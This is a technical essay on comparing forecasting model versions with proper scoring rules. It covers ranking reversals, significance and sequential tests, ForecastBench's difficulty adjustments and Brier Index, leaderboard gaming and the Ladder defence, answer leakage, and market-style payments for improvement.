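Some pairs of versions keep their order under every proper rule. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) gives three conditions that together guarantee this. One version's information must include all of the other's, both must correctly model what their information implies, and neither may have errors from estimating its parameters on limited data.

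These conditions are enough because extra information, such as the weather simulation in the earlier example, can't raise the expected loss of an honest report under any proper rule. If version 2 has all of version 1's data and more, and both report the correct probability given their data, version 2's expected loss is no higher than version 1's under any such rule.

If any of the conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the rule. Patton shows this mostly with forecasts of a mean, for which the counterpart of the proper rules is a family of losses that includes squared error. In one example, a small shock moves the number up or down by 1 with equal probability, and a rare crisis lowers it by 5. One forecaster can see the small shocks and the other can see the crises. The one who sees the crises ranks first under losses that put more weight on low values, but second under losses that put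 more weight on high values.

Estimation error can have the same effect. Patton simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous five, and estimated two models from 36 observations at a time. The correctly specified model, which used five past values, ranked higher under squared error. A simpler model with two past values ranked higher when the loss was lopsided enough, because it had fewer parameters to estimate with error. Adding variables that matter can therefore make a new version rank below the old one under some of these losses.

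Patton also compared two forecasts of the whole distribution of simulated daily stock returns. One assumed a bell curve, which was the wrong shape, and the other used the frequencies of the last 100 returns. He scored them by a weighted sum of Brier losses on every question of the form "will the return be below z?". The raw frequencies scored better when most of the weight was on large falls, but the bell curve scored better when both tails had equal weight.

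Patton's real data were forecasts of American inflation between 1982 and 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve's staff did better than surveyed professional forecasters, who did better than surveyed consumers, but other losses reversed both comparisons. With at most 136 quarters of data, none of the differences was statistically significant. One professional forecaster, however, beat another under every loss Patton tried.

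### Beating an old version under one rule only

A builder might hope that calibration would prevent reversals. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration carries over from Brier loss to every bounded proper rule. The calibration error under such a rule is at most a constant times the square root of the error under Brier loss, so it vanishes whenever the Brier error does. The theorem doesn't cover log loss, which is unbounded.

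Improvement over an existing forecaster doesn't carry over in this way. Foster and Hart call it "calibeating" when a new forecaster's loss is no higher than the old forecaster's would be after recalibration. In their example, the event happens on five of ten occasions. The old forecaster says 0.2 five times and 0.8 five times. The new one says 0.5 six times, 0 twice and 1 twice. Both are perfectly calibrated.

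The new forecaster has the lower Brier loss, 0.15 against 0.16 (0.30 against 0.32 on the doubled scale Foster and Hart use), and the lower log loss, 0.416 against 0.500. But the old forecaster has the lower spherical loss, which is 0.1754 above that of perfect foresight, compared with 0.1757 for the new forecaster. This difference persists if the ten occasions repeat forever, though it is tiny.

The rankings disagree because each forecaster has information the other lacks. Whenever the old forecaster gave 0.2 and the new one gave 0.5, the event never happened, so a builder who looked at both forecasts could have forecast 0. Foster and Hart's remedy is to calibrate the new forecasts within every combination of old and new forecast. The old forecasts then add no further information, which in effect restores Patton's condition that one forecaster's information includes the other's. Foster and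 Hart prove that a randomised procedure can get arbitrarily close to this calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes. Its forecasts then score at least as well as the old ones, up to a small error, under every bounded proper rule.

A simpler recipe is to forecast the average past outcome on occasions when the old forecaster gave the same forecast. This works for rules whose losses change smoothly with the report, such as Brier loss and the spherical rule, but it can fail badly if evaluators instead count wrong yes-or-no calls. Suppose the old forecaster always gives the same number and the outcomes alternate between no and yes, starting with no. The running average is then one half before every no and below one half before every yes. If a report of one half counts as a yes, the recipe gets every call wrong, while any constant call is wrong only half the time.

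### A builder with a limited model

A builder who can't reproduce the true probabilities must choose which errors to make, and the best choice depends on the announced scoring rule. Suppose three kinds of day are equally common, with chances of rain of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.25, but the model can issue only two different probabilities, so two kinds of day must share a forecast. Under any strictly proper rule, the best shared forecast is the pair's average chance of rain, so the builder only has to choose which pair to merge.

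| | Reports for the three kinds of day | Excess log loss | Excess Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the two drier kinds | 0.06, 0.06, 0.25 | 0.0171 | 0.0017 |
| Merge the two wetter kinds | 0.01, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.0113 | 0.0033 |

A builder should merge the drier days if evaluators use Brier loss and the wetter days if they use log loss. Both choices are honest, since each model gives the correct frequency for every group it distinguishes. But if evaluators announce Brier loss for version 1 and then switch to log loss for version 2, version 1 may rank lower only because its builder optimized for Brier loss.

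Patton proves a general result of this kind for forecasts of an average. If the model can match the truth, the same parameters are best under every loss in the family. If it can't, the best parameters may depend on the loss. In his example, the outcome depends on the square of a variable, but the forecaster fits a straight line. With the values he plots, the best slope is 2 under squared error, 1 under a second loss and 4 under a third. All three losses would reward an honest report of the average.

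He therefore advises evaluators to announce the exact loss they will use, since asking for honest probabilities and promising some proper rule doesn't give the builder a definite target. He also warns builders that, with limited data, a model fitted to the announced loss can do worse on that loss than a model fitted to a different one, if fitting to the different loss gives more stable estimates.

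### Language models trained under five proper rules

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of rule matters in training. Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose proprietary software built the dataset, and the other two are academics at INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania. The team trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using a different strictly proper rule to reward each copy. They then tested all five on 965 other questions, 28.5% of which resolved as yes.

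Besides the log, Brier and spherical rules, Turtel and colleagues used two rules defined by their threshold weights. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it near one half. For each training question the model wrote eight answers, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. Many versions of this method also divide the rewards by their spread within the group. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it would make the size of the reward depend on which forecasts the model happened to produce.

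The main test scored five answers to each question separately and averaged the results. The table shows log losses, which are the paper's log scores with the sign reversed. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model writes in.

| Trained on | Log loss | Brier loss | Calibration error | Average tokens |
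|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 2,692 |
| No forecasting training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 663 |

The log-trained model had the best log loss and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier loss, as one would expect if models do best on the loss they were trained to minimize. However, the two models differ by only 0.0005 in Brier loss, and the pattern disappears when the test changes.

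| Test | Log loss, log-trained | Log loss, Brier-trained | Brier loss, log-trained | Brier loss, Brier-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers, scored separately | 0.5132 | 0.5185 | 0.1653 | 0.1648 |
| One answer | 0.5170 | 0.5160 | 0.1665 | 0.1655 |
| Median of five answers | 0.5050 | 0.5029 | 0.1627 | 0.1610 |
| Average of three training runs | 0.5126 | 0.5242 | 0.1651 | 0.1662 |

With one answer per question, or the median of five, the Brier-trained model did better on both losses. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each scoring rule, using different random seeds, the log-trained models did better on both losses on average. The Brier losses of the three Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about nine times the gap in the main test. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a ranking reversal.

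The evidence that training helped is much stronger. The Brier-trained model's Brier loss was lower than the untrained model's by 0.0118 to 0.0314 (95% confidence interval), and the interval for the log-trained model is almost the same. The paper gives no such interval for the difference between the two trained models.

The two rules seemed to produce different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each forecaster's error into bias, lack of information, and noise unrelated to the outcome. The Brier-trained models had more information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less noise. This difference appeared across the repeated runs. It also fits the finding that taking the median of five answers, which cancels some noise, helped the Brier-trained model more.

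The unequal answer lengths make it harder to attribute these differences to the rules alone. The model trained on Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as many tokens per answer as the one trained on the spherical rule, so the five copies used different amounts of computation. Turtel and colleagues also used the same learning rate and other settings for every rule, and a rule that did badly might have done better with settings chosen for it.

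## Comparing versions on finite and changing sets of questions

A correct version can rank below a wrong one by chance, even if both answer the same questions under the same scoring rule. The paired loss difference, one version's loss minus another's on the same question, shows how likely this is. In the rain example, version 1's log loss minus version 2's is 0.154 on a wet day and −0.288 on a dry one. With a 0.70 chance of rain, the difference averages 0.0216 in version 2's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.202, more than nine times the average.

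Over 100 independent days, the average difference has a standard deviation of about 0.020. By the normal approximation, version 2 then has the higher average loss about 14 times in 100. (An exact count gives 16, because version 2 wins only if it rains on at least 66 of the days.) Evaluators who want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, need

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.202 / 0.0216)² ≈ 690 days

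If version 1 had said 0.65 instead of 0.60, they would need about 2,700.

Pairing saves a lot of data. Both versions have higher losses on dry days, so subtracting one loss from the other removes much of the variation. Evaluators who tested the versions on separate sets of days would need about 3,100 days for each.

The scores of leading entries in real competitions are often too close to show which entry is better. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, ran paired tests on the top ten entries in a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used 8,400 test cases that had played no part in selecting those ten. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

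### When the questions are related

These sample sizes assume independent days, but wet days tend to follow wet days. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test in 1995 that allows for this. Put the questions in time order, write d̄ for the average loss difference, and compute

DM = d̄ / √(V / n), with V = c₀ + 2(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m)

where c₀ is the variance of the differences and c_k is the covariance between differences k questions apart. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. If the differences are uncorrelated, V is just the variance, and this is the ordinary paired test. For forecasts issued daily and looking h days ahead, evaluators usually include covariances up to h − 1 days apart, because the forecast periods overlap.

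Suppose the correlation between one day's rain and the next day's is 0.3, falling to 0.09 for days two apart and 0.027 for days three apart. V is then about 1.86 times the variance, so the evaluators need about 1,280 days instead of 690.

The test assumes that the loss differences behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs a meaningful time order. Fifty questions about the consequences of one election may all depend on who wins, whatever order they come in, so evaluators have to treat them as a group.

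### Checking the results as they arrive

Evaluators who watch a live leaderboard rarely fix the number of questions in advance. Suppose two versions are equally good and the evaluators run a significance test at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result. They will declare a winner about 19% of the time. If they keep checking forever, they will eventually declare one.

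Sequential tests avoid this problem by treating the comparison as a series of bets. The evaluators start with one dollar of play money and bet that version 2 is better. After each day they multiply the money by 1 + λd, where d is version 1's loss minus version 2's and λ is a stake they chose before seeing the outcome. If version 2 is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and a theorem of Jean Ville shows that it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The evaluators can therefore check every day and declare version 2 better once they have 20 dollars, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

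In the rain example the best stake is 0.487, which multiplies the money by 1.075 on a wet day and 0.860 on a dry one. At that stake, reaching 20 dollars takes about 560 days on average. Evaluators who don't know the best stake beforehand will usually take longer.

Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel developed tests of this kind for yes-or-no forecasts. The tests are valid for any number of questions and require no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas extended the approach to test whether one forecaster is better on average, even if the other is sometimes better. They also provide a running confidence interval for the average difference, which evaluators can check at any time. Their main results require bounded losses, so evaluators who use log loss must either keep reported probabilities a fixed distance from 0 and 1 or use one of Choe and Ramdas's alternative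 methods for unbounded scores.

### Why averages on different questions mislead

Evaluators can't pair the losses if versions answer different questions, and differences in the plain averages may then reflect the questions more than the versions. Even a forecaster who reports the true probability b has an expected Brier loss of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.21 for the rain example and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. If version 1 is used in a desert where the chance of rain is 5% and reports 20%, its forecast is badly wrong, but its expected loss is 0.07, a third of version 2's.

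When a set of questions mixes different base rates, the average score also gives some forecasting skills more weight than others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions at a 50% base rate and 50 at a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but only gives the base rate on the 50% questions has an average Brier loss of 0.125. Another forecaster who only gives the base rate on the 5% questions, but lowers the loss on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, has a better average of about 0.10.

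Ranking by calibration instead would place some less useful forecasts above more useful ones. Paleka and colleagues use the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, but their forecasts are clearly more useful and have a lower average Brier loss (0.0085 against 0.0099) and log loss (0.032 against 0.056).

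### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

One remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty and subtract it from the loss. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes estimating forecasters' expertise and the difficulty of events together, on one scale. ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, applies a similar idea to language models.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains only questions about events that have not happened yet. A new round opens every two weeks, so models released a year apart answer different questions. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which apply fixed templates to series such as share prices and conflict counts. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The benchmark first ranked forecasters by plain Brier loss, but *How well can large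 language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) explains that this stopped working once forecasters answered different sets of questions.

For dataset questions, the institute fits a model with an effect for each forecaster and one for each question:

loss = overall average + forecaster effect + question difficulty + error

It then subtracts the estimated difficulty from each loss. Suppose a group of human experts answered only round A, a new model answered only round B, and an older model answered both. The table shows invented average Brier losses.

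| | Round A | Round B |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.10 | |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| New model | | 0.14 |

The older model is 0.04 behind the experts on round A, and the new model is 0.03 ahead of the older one on round B. The adjustment therefore puts the new model 0.01 behind the experts, although the new model and the experts never answered the same question. This assumes the older model would still be 0.04 behind the experts on round B. If its knowledge has gone out of date and the gap has widened to 0.06, the new model is actually 0.03 behind. ForecastBench limits this risk by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cut-off.

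For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price is 0.80 and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.04. A version that forecast 0.70 has a Brier loss of 0.09 and an adjusted loss of 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. A negative adjusted loss means the version had a lower Brier loss than the market price.

Neither adjustment changes the order of forecasters who answered the same questions, since it subtracts the same amount from each forecaster's score. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, confirms this for market prices in 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. Honest reporting also remains the best strategy as long as the builder can't influence the estimated difficulty. This is mostly true when the estimate comes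 from market prices. The estimates for dataset questions depend partly on the entrants' own losses, but a single entry among hundreds has little influence.

The adjustment can still favour a version that happens to get harder questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, found that the average forecaster's squared error rises by only about 0.67 for each one-unit rise in the market's. Forecasters therefore look better relative to the market on questions where the market's error is large.

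### Missing forecasts and the Brier Index

Evaluators must also decide how to score a model that gives no answer. In ForecastBench's original rules, a blank on a market question counted as the crowd's forecast on the due date, and a blank on a dataset question counted as 0.5. Karger and colleagues admitted that the market rule might seem too generous, but they did not want to favor entrants who copied prices from the websites. The market rule gave builders a reason to skip any market question where they trusted the crowd more than their own model, and it raised the rank of models that did so.

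According to Dominus, a model must now answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and every blank counts as a forecast of 0.5. A blank has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens. An honest report of p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so there is no reason to skip. Leaving the question blank raises the expected loss by 0.04 for a builder who believes the probability is 0.70. However, a model with technical faults can drop in the ranking even if its actual forecasts are good.

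Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index instead of the Brier loss:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier loss) × 100%

The index gives 50% to a forecaster who always says 0.5 and 100% to one with perfect foresight. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and claimed it was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier loss falls. They withdrew the claim after readers objected. With only one question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, so a builder who believes the probability is 0.70 gets the highest expected score by reporting 1.

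The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier loss then varies less. Suppose a builder faces ten independent questions, thinks each has a 0.70 probability of resolving yes, and reports the same probability for all of them. The best report is about 0.724. With 500 such questions it is about 0.7004, which is close enough to the honest 0.70 for most purposes.

The index doesn't alter the ranking because the institute averages the losses before taking the square root. If it took the root for each question first, it would rank forecasters by absolute error.

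Index values from different dates are not comparable, however. Adjusted losses can be negative, so the software adds a constant before taking the square root. For market questions, the constant is the average difficulty of the resolved questions, which changes over time. Dominus shows the effect on ForecastBench's human benchmark, a group of superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Their adjusted loss on market questions is −0.0173. In April a lower constant gave them an index of 80.3. In August 2026 the constant was 0.0769 and their index was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. A builder who compared an April index with an August one could mistake a change in the constant for a decline in performance.

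### Can models be compared with people who left in 2024?

By 11 August 2026, a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, with an index of 76.6 against 75.6. Their adjusted losses differed by 0.0047, but the 95% confidence interval for each was about 0.034 wide. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall.

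Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) calls it "extrapolated, not head-to-head". The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, while AI systems keep improving and answer new ones. The company's *Not So Fast*, published after the parity claim, adds that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research suggests they do better in teams.

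Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute doesn't dispute the main fact. Bastani and colleagues had already acknowledged that GPT-4.5, then the top model, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its standing relative to them was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". In its July post, the institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and says that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming people. It promises a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

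Some evidence suggests that the adjustment works reasonably well. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier loss. Dominus also reweighted the superforecasters' market questions to resemble the full pool, which moved their adjusted loss only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But only 57 of those questions had resolved, and neither check can show how superforecasters would do on this year's questions.

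Good Judgment also objects that models can copy the market prices in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. Dominus calculated that a model that only repeated the price would have had a market index of 70.9 in August 2026. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher.

A direct contest avoids the extrapolation but is still subject to sampling error. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, but the p-value was 0.935, so the contest gives almost no indication of which side is better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The contest results are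 compatible with equal performance but do not show that AI forecasters are better.

### When builders can choose the questions

Ranking by average Brier loss encourages forecasters to skip questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster whose average loss is a(1 − a), with a below one half, should skip every question with a probability between a and 1 − a, even if they know the exact probability.

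Suppose version 2's average Brier loss so far is 0.15. An honest answer is expected to lower that average only if the probability is below about 18% or above about 82%, so the builder should skip the rain question. If the probability is between about 39% and 61%, an honest answer will raise the average whatever the outcome, because even the smaller of the two possible losses exceeds 0.15. Because the scoring rule is proper, honest probabilities are still best on every question the builder answers, but the ranking now partly measures how well builders avoid uncertain questions.

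The problem remains if the platform scores forecasters relative to the crowd and averages those scores. When the crowd's forecast is 5%, a forecaster who knows that the event won't happen can beat it by only 0.0025. A forecaster whose usual lead is larger than that will lower their average by sharing what they know.

Platforms can instead add up the relative scores, so that any expected gain raises a forecaster's expected total. Sempere and Lawsen show that this rewards copying. Suppose two forecasters say 0.60 and 0.80, and a third, who knows nothing, submits their average, 0.70. If it rains, the third has a Brier loss of 0.09 and the others average 0.10. If it stays dry, the losses are 0.49 and 0.50. The copier gains 0.01 either way, so copying the crowd raises a forecaster's total on every question where people disagree.

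Relative scores also depend on who else takes part. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could improve their main account's relative score by using puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the same questions. This would also improve the relative scores of everyone else who answered those questions, so the trick works best on questions that few rivals have answered.

The time when questions resolve can also affect which ones are scored, even if every builder must forecast all of them. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue certain technology companies within four years. The question could resolve yes at any time but could resolve no only at the end, when the forecaster expected to have stopped caring about the score. If evaluators rank versions after one year and count only resolved questions, a question like this can count only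 if it resolves yes. Reporting a probability of 1 therefore gives the best expected score, whatever the builder believes.

### Reusing a test set

A fixed set of questions prevents builders from choosing which ones to answer, but if evaluators reuse the set, builders can learn the outcomes from their scores. Suppose evaluators publish each version's average log loss over the same 100 past days. A builder changes the reported probability of rain for one day from 0.60 to 0.70 and resubmits. The average falls by 0.0015 if that day was wet and rises by 0.0029 if it was dry, so the builder can tell which it was.

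A single score can reveal several outcomes at once. On three days, let a model report 0.525, 0.550 and 0.599, so that the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The total log loss is

2.456 − 0.1x₁ − 0.2x₂ − 0.4x₃

where each x is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The eight possible combinations of weather give eight different totals, so the builder can read all three outcomes from the score.

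Once the builder knows that a day was wet, reporting a probability of 1 gives the lowest loss for that day. Log loss is still proper, because 1 is now what the builder believes about that day. But the evaluators wanted the probability that the model would give without knowing the outcome, since it must forecast future days that way. A version that memorised all 100 outcomes would have a log loss of zero on the test but might be no better than version 1 on any new day.

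Builders can overfit a test set without meaning to. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions, and their average losses vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The version with the lowest loss will appear about 0.037 better than it really is, which is more than the true difference between versions 1 and 2.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that uses this effect deliberately. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that scored better than chance, and answers each question by majority vote among them. With k submissions and n test questions, the vote's apparent error rate falls below one half by an amount proportional to √(k/n), but the vote does no better than chance on new questions. Blum and Hardt demonstrated the attack with 4,000 hidden answers and a leaderboard that, like Kaggle's, rounded scores to five decimal places.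 They say it also works for the capped log loss that Kaggle often uses.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's defence is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. Their Ladder mechanism works as follows:

1. The organisers choose a step size η and set the best score so far to infinity.
2. When a builder submits a version, the organisers compute its average loss on the hidden test set.
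3. If that loss is more than η below the best score so far, they round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and make it the new best score.
4. Otherwise they publish the old best score again, so the builder learns only that the version was not a clear improvement.

The mechanism need not give an accurate score for every version. It only has to keep the published best score close to the lowest true loss among the versions submitted so far. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest gap between the two at any point. For losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, they prove that with high probability this error is at most a constant times

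(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

even if the builder uses every published score to design the next version.

The proof counts the different histories of published scores that a builder could see. Their number is limited because the best score can fall only about 1/η times, and the organisers publish nothing new between falls. This also limits the number of versions the builder could submit, so an ordinary bound on sampling error can cover all of them. A smaller step η makes the published scores more precise but reveals more information, and a step of about the size of the error bound balances the two.

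The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard, 100 times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large. But the Ladder needs a lot of data, since halving the error takes about eight times as many test questions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(ln k / n), so a method with a better guarantee than the Ladder's might be possible.

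Organisers may not know what step to choose, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it to s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the paired loss differences between the new entry and the best one so far. For versions 1 and 2 on 100 days, this step is about 0.020, so version 2 would earn a new score only about half the time. Builders who make small but real improvements must often wait for a new score.

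Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to re-rank 1,785 real submissions to the photo-quality contest, and the results were very close to Kaggle's own ranking. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it reduces overfitting.

The guarantee requires bounded losses, so organisers who use log loss must clip the probabilities first. It also assumes that no builder shares information between several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

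### Answers that reach later versions

Asking about future events, as ForecastBench does, prevents builders from learning the outcomes before their models forecast. But the outcomes may not be known for months or years, so many researchers test models on questions about past events instead. A newer version may then have an advantage because its training data include the answers.

A little leakage can distort a ranking. Suppose version 1 is retrained on newer data that includes the outcomes for 3.5% of the test days but doesn't otherwise improve its forecasts. It has zero log loss on those days and still reports 0.60 on the rest. Its expected loss falls by about 0.022, as much as it would if the version reported the correct probability of 0.70 every day.

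Paleka and colleagues found several ways for answers to leak, including past questions that give away their own answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and researchers put the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researchers could already know the answer only if it was no. In one published set of test questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. In another, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons. In a third, which researchers had generated from news articles, simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts.

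Search tools can also return information from after the date limit that researchers set. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. Searches for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

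A model's stated knowledge cut-off is not a reliable safeguard either. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. They note that it may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or using only questions that resolve after the model's release.

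Paleka and colleagues have no proof that leakage inflated any published result. If leakage helps all versions equally, as it could when a question gives away its own answer, the ranking may not change. But an answer in the newer version's training data helps only that version, so comparisons across versions are especially vulnerable to leakage.

### Changes of unit

Evaluators can also create or hide apparent progress by changing the unit of measurement. Language models forecast text one token at a time, and developers often report the average log loss per token. Models divide text into tokens differently, so these averages are not comparable. Suppose model A divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and model B divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. Model A has the lower loss per token, but model B has the lower total loss, 480 compared with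 500.

The total loss is the better basis for comparison because the token losses add up to the log loss of the whole passage. Dividing the total by the number of bytes, and by ln 2 to convert it to bits, gives 0.72 bits per byte for model A and 0.69 for model B. Both models must see the same text and the same amount of preceding context. The figure can slightly overstate a model's loss, since most models could produce the same passage from more than one sequence of tokens and evaluators normally count only one.

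Changing the scoring scale can change a forecast of progress even when the ranking stays the same. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' results over time to estimate when they would match superforecasters. The estimated date was March 2027 with Brier loss and May 2027 with the Brier Index. The dates differ because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

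## Paying a builder for improvement over the previous version

Evaluators who can measure progress between versions may also want to pay for it. An improvement payment is the previous version's loss minus the new version's loss on the same question:

payment = L(q₁, x) − L(q₂, x)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that versions 1 and 2 reported. If the payment is negative, the builder owes money.

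A builder who inherits version 1 from somebody else and acts only once does best by reporting honestly. The new report can't change version 1's loss, so the builder maximises expected payment by minimising version 2's expected loss. Under a strictly proper loss, only the honest report does that. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) makes the same argument about traders who get one chance to move a market's forecast.

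In the rain example, a builder who replaces 0.60 with 0.70 is paid the paired loss difference, which averages 0.0216. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the builder's belief and version 1's report. If version 1's report had already been 0.70, the divergence would be zero, and any change would have a negative expected payment.

Improvement payments also reward partial progress, unlike a prize for reaching a fixed target. In 2006 Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the first team to improve its film-rating predictions by 10%. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) object in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* that under such a prize, a 9.9% improvement earns nothing and a 20% improvement earns no more than a 10% improvement.

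### Markets that pay for improvement

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market based on these payments. A patron posts a starting forecast. Anyone can replace the current forecast if they agree to receive the score of the new forecast and pay the score of the old one. The table shows what happens under log loss if the patron starts at 0.50, one trader moves the forecast to 0.60 and another then moves it to 0.70.

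| | Rain | No rain | Expected, if the chance of rain is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader who moves 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0607 |
| Trader who moves 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.154 | −0.288 | 0.0216 |
| Total that the patron pays | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.0823 |

The loss at 0.60 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out of the total. The patron pays the loss of the starting forecast minus the loss of the final one, however many traders took part. Log loss is never negative, so the patron can't pay more than the starting forecast's loss. If the starting forecast is 0.50, this maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693. With n outcomes and equal starting probabilities, the maximum is ln n.

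Hanson shows that if a patron starts the market at her own belief, her expected cost is at most the entropy of that belief, which is 0.611 for a belief of 0.70. She would pay that much on average only if the traders always ended up certain of the outcome.

Hanson prefers log loss for markets that cover many related events. Suppose a trader bets that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday. Under log loss, the bet leaves the market's probability of rain on Monday unchanged. With three or more outcomes, only logarithmic rules have this property. Log loss therefore helps builders who know about one part of a problem improve that part without disturbing the rest.

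Abernethy and Frongillo extended the idea from probabilities to machine-learning models in general. Their Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism works as follows:

1. The sponsor posts a starting hypothesis, which can be a probability, a list of predictions or the parameters of a model.
2. A participant proposes an update and pays a cost set by the mechanism.
3. The sponsor posts the updated hypothesis, and other participants can then build on it.
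4. After the last update, the sponsor closes the market and releases the test data.
5. Each participant receives a payout, which equals the cost they paid plus the old hypothesis's loss minus the new one's.

The cost works as a deposit. If the sponsor charges at least the largest loss that an update could bring, no participant can end up in debt and default. For the move from 0.60 to 0.70 the deposit is 0.288, and the payout is 0.442 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. (The paper's payout formula for log loss has a ratio upside down. As printed, it would reward updates that make the forecast worse.)

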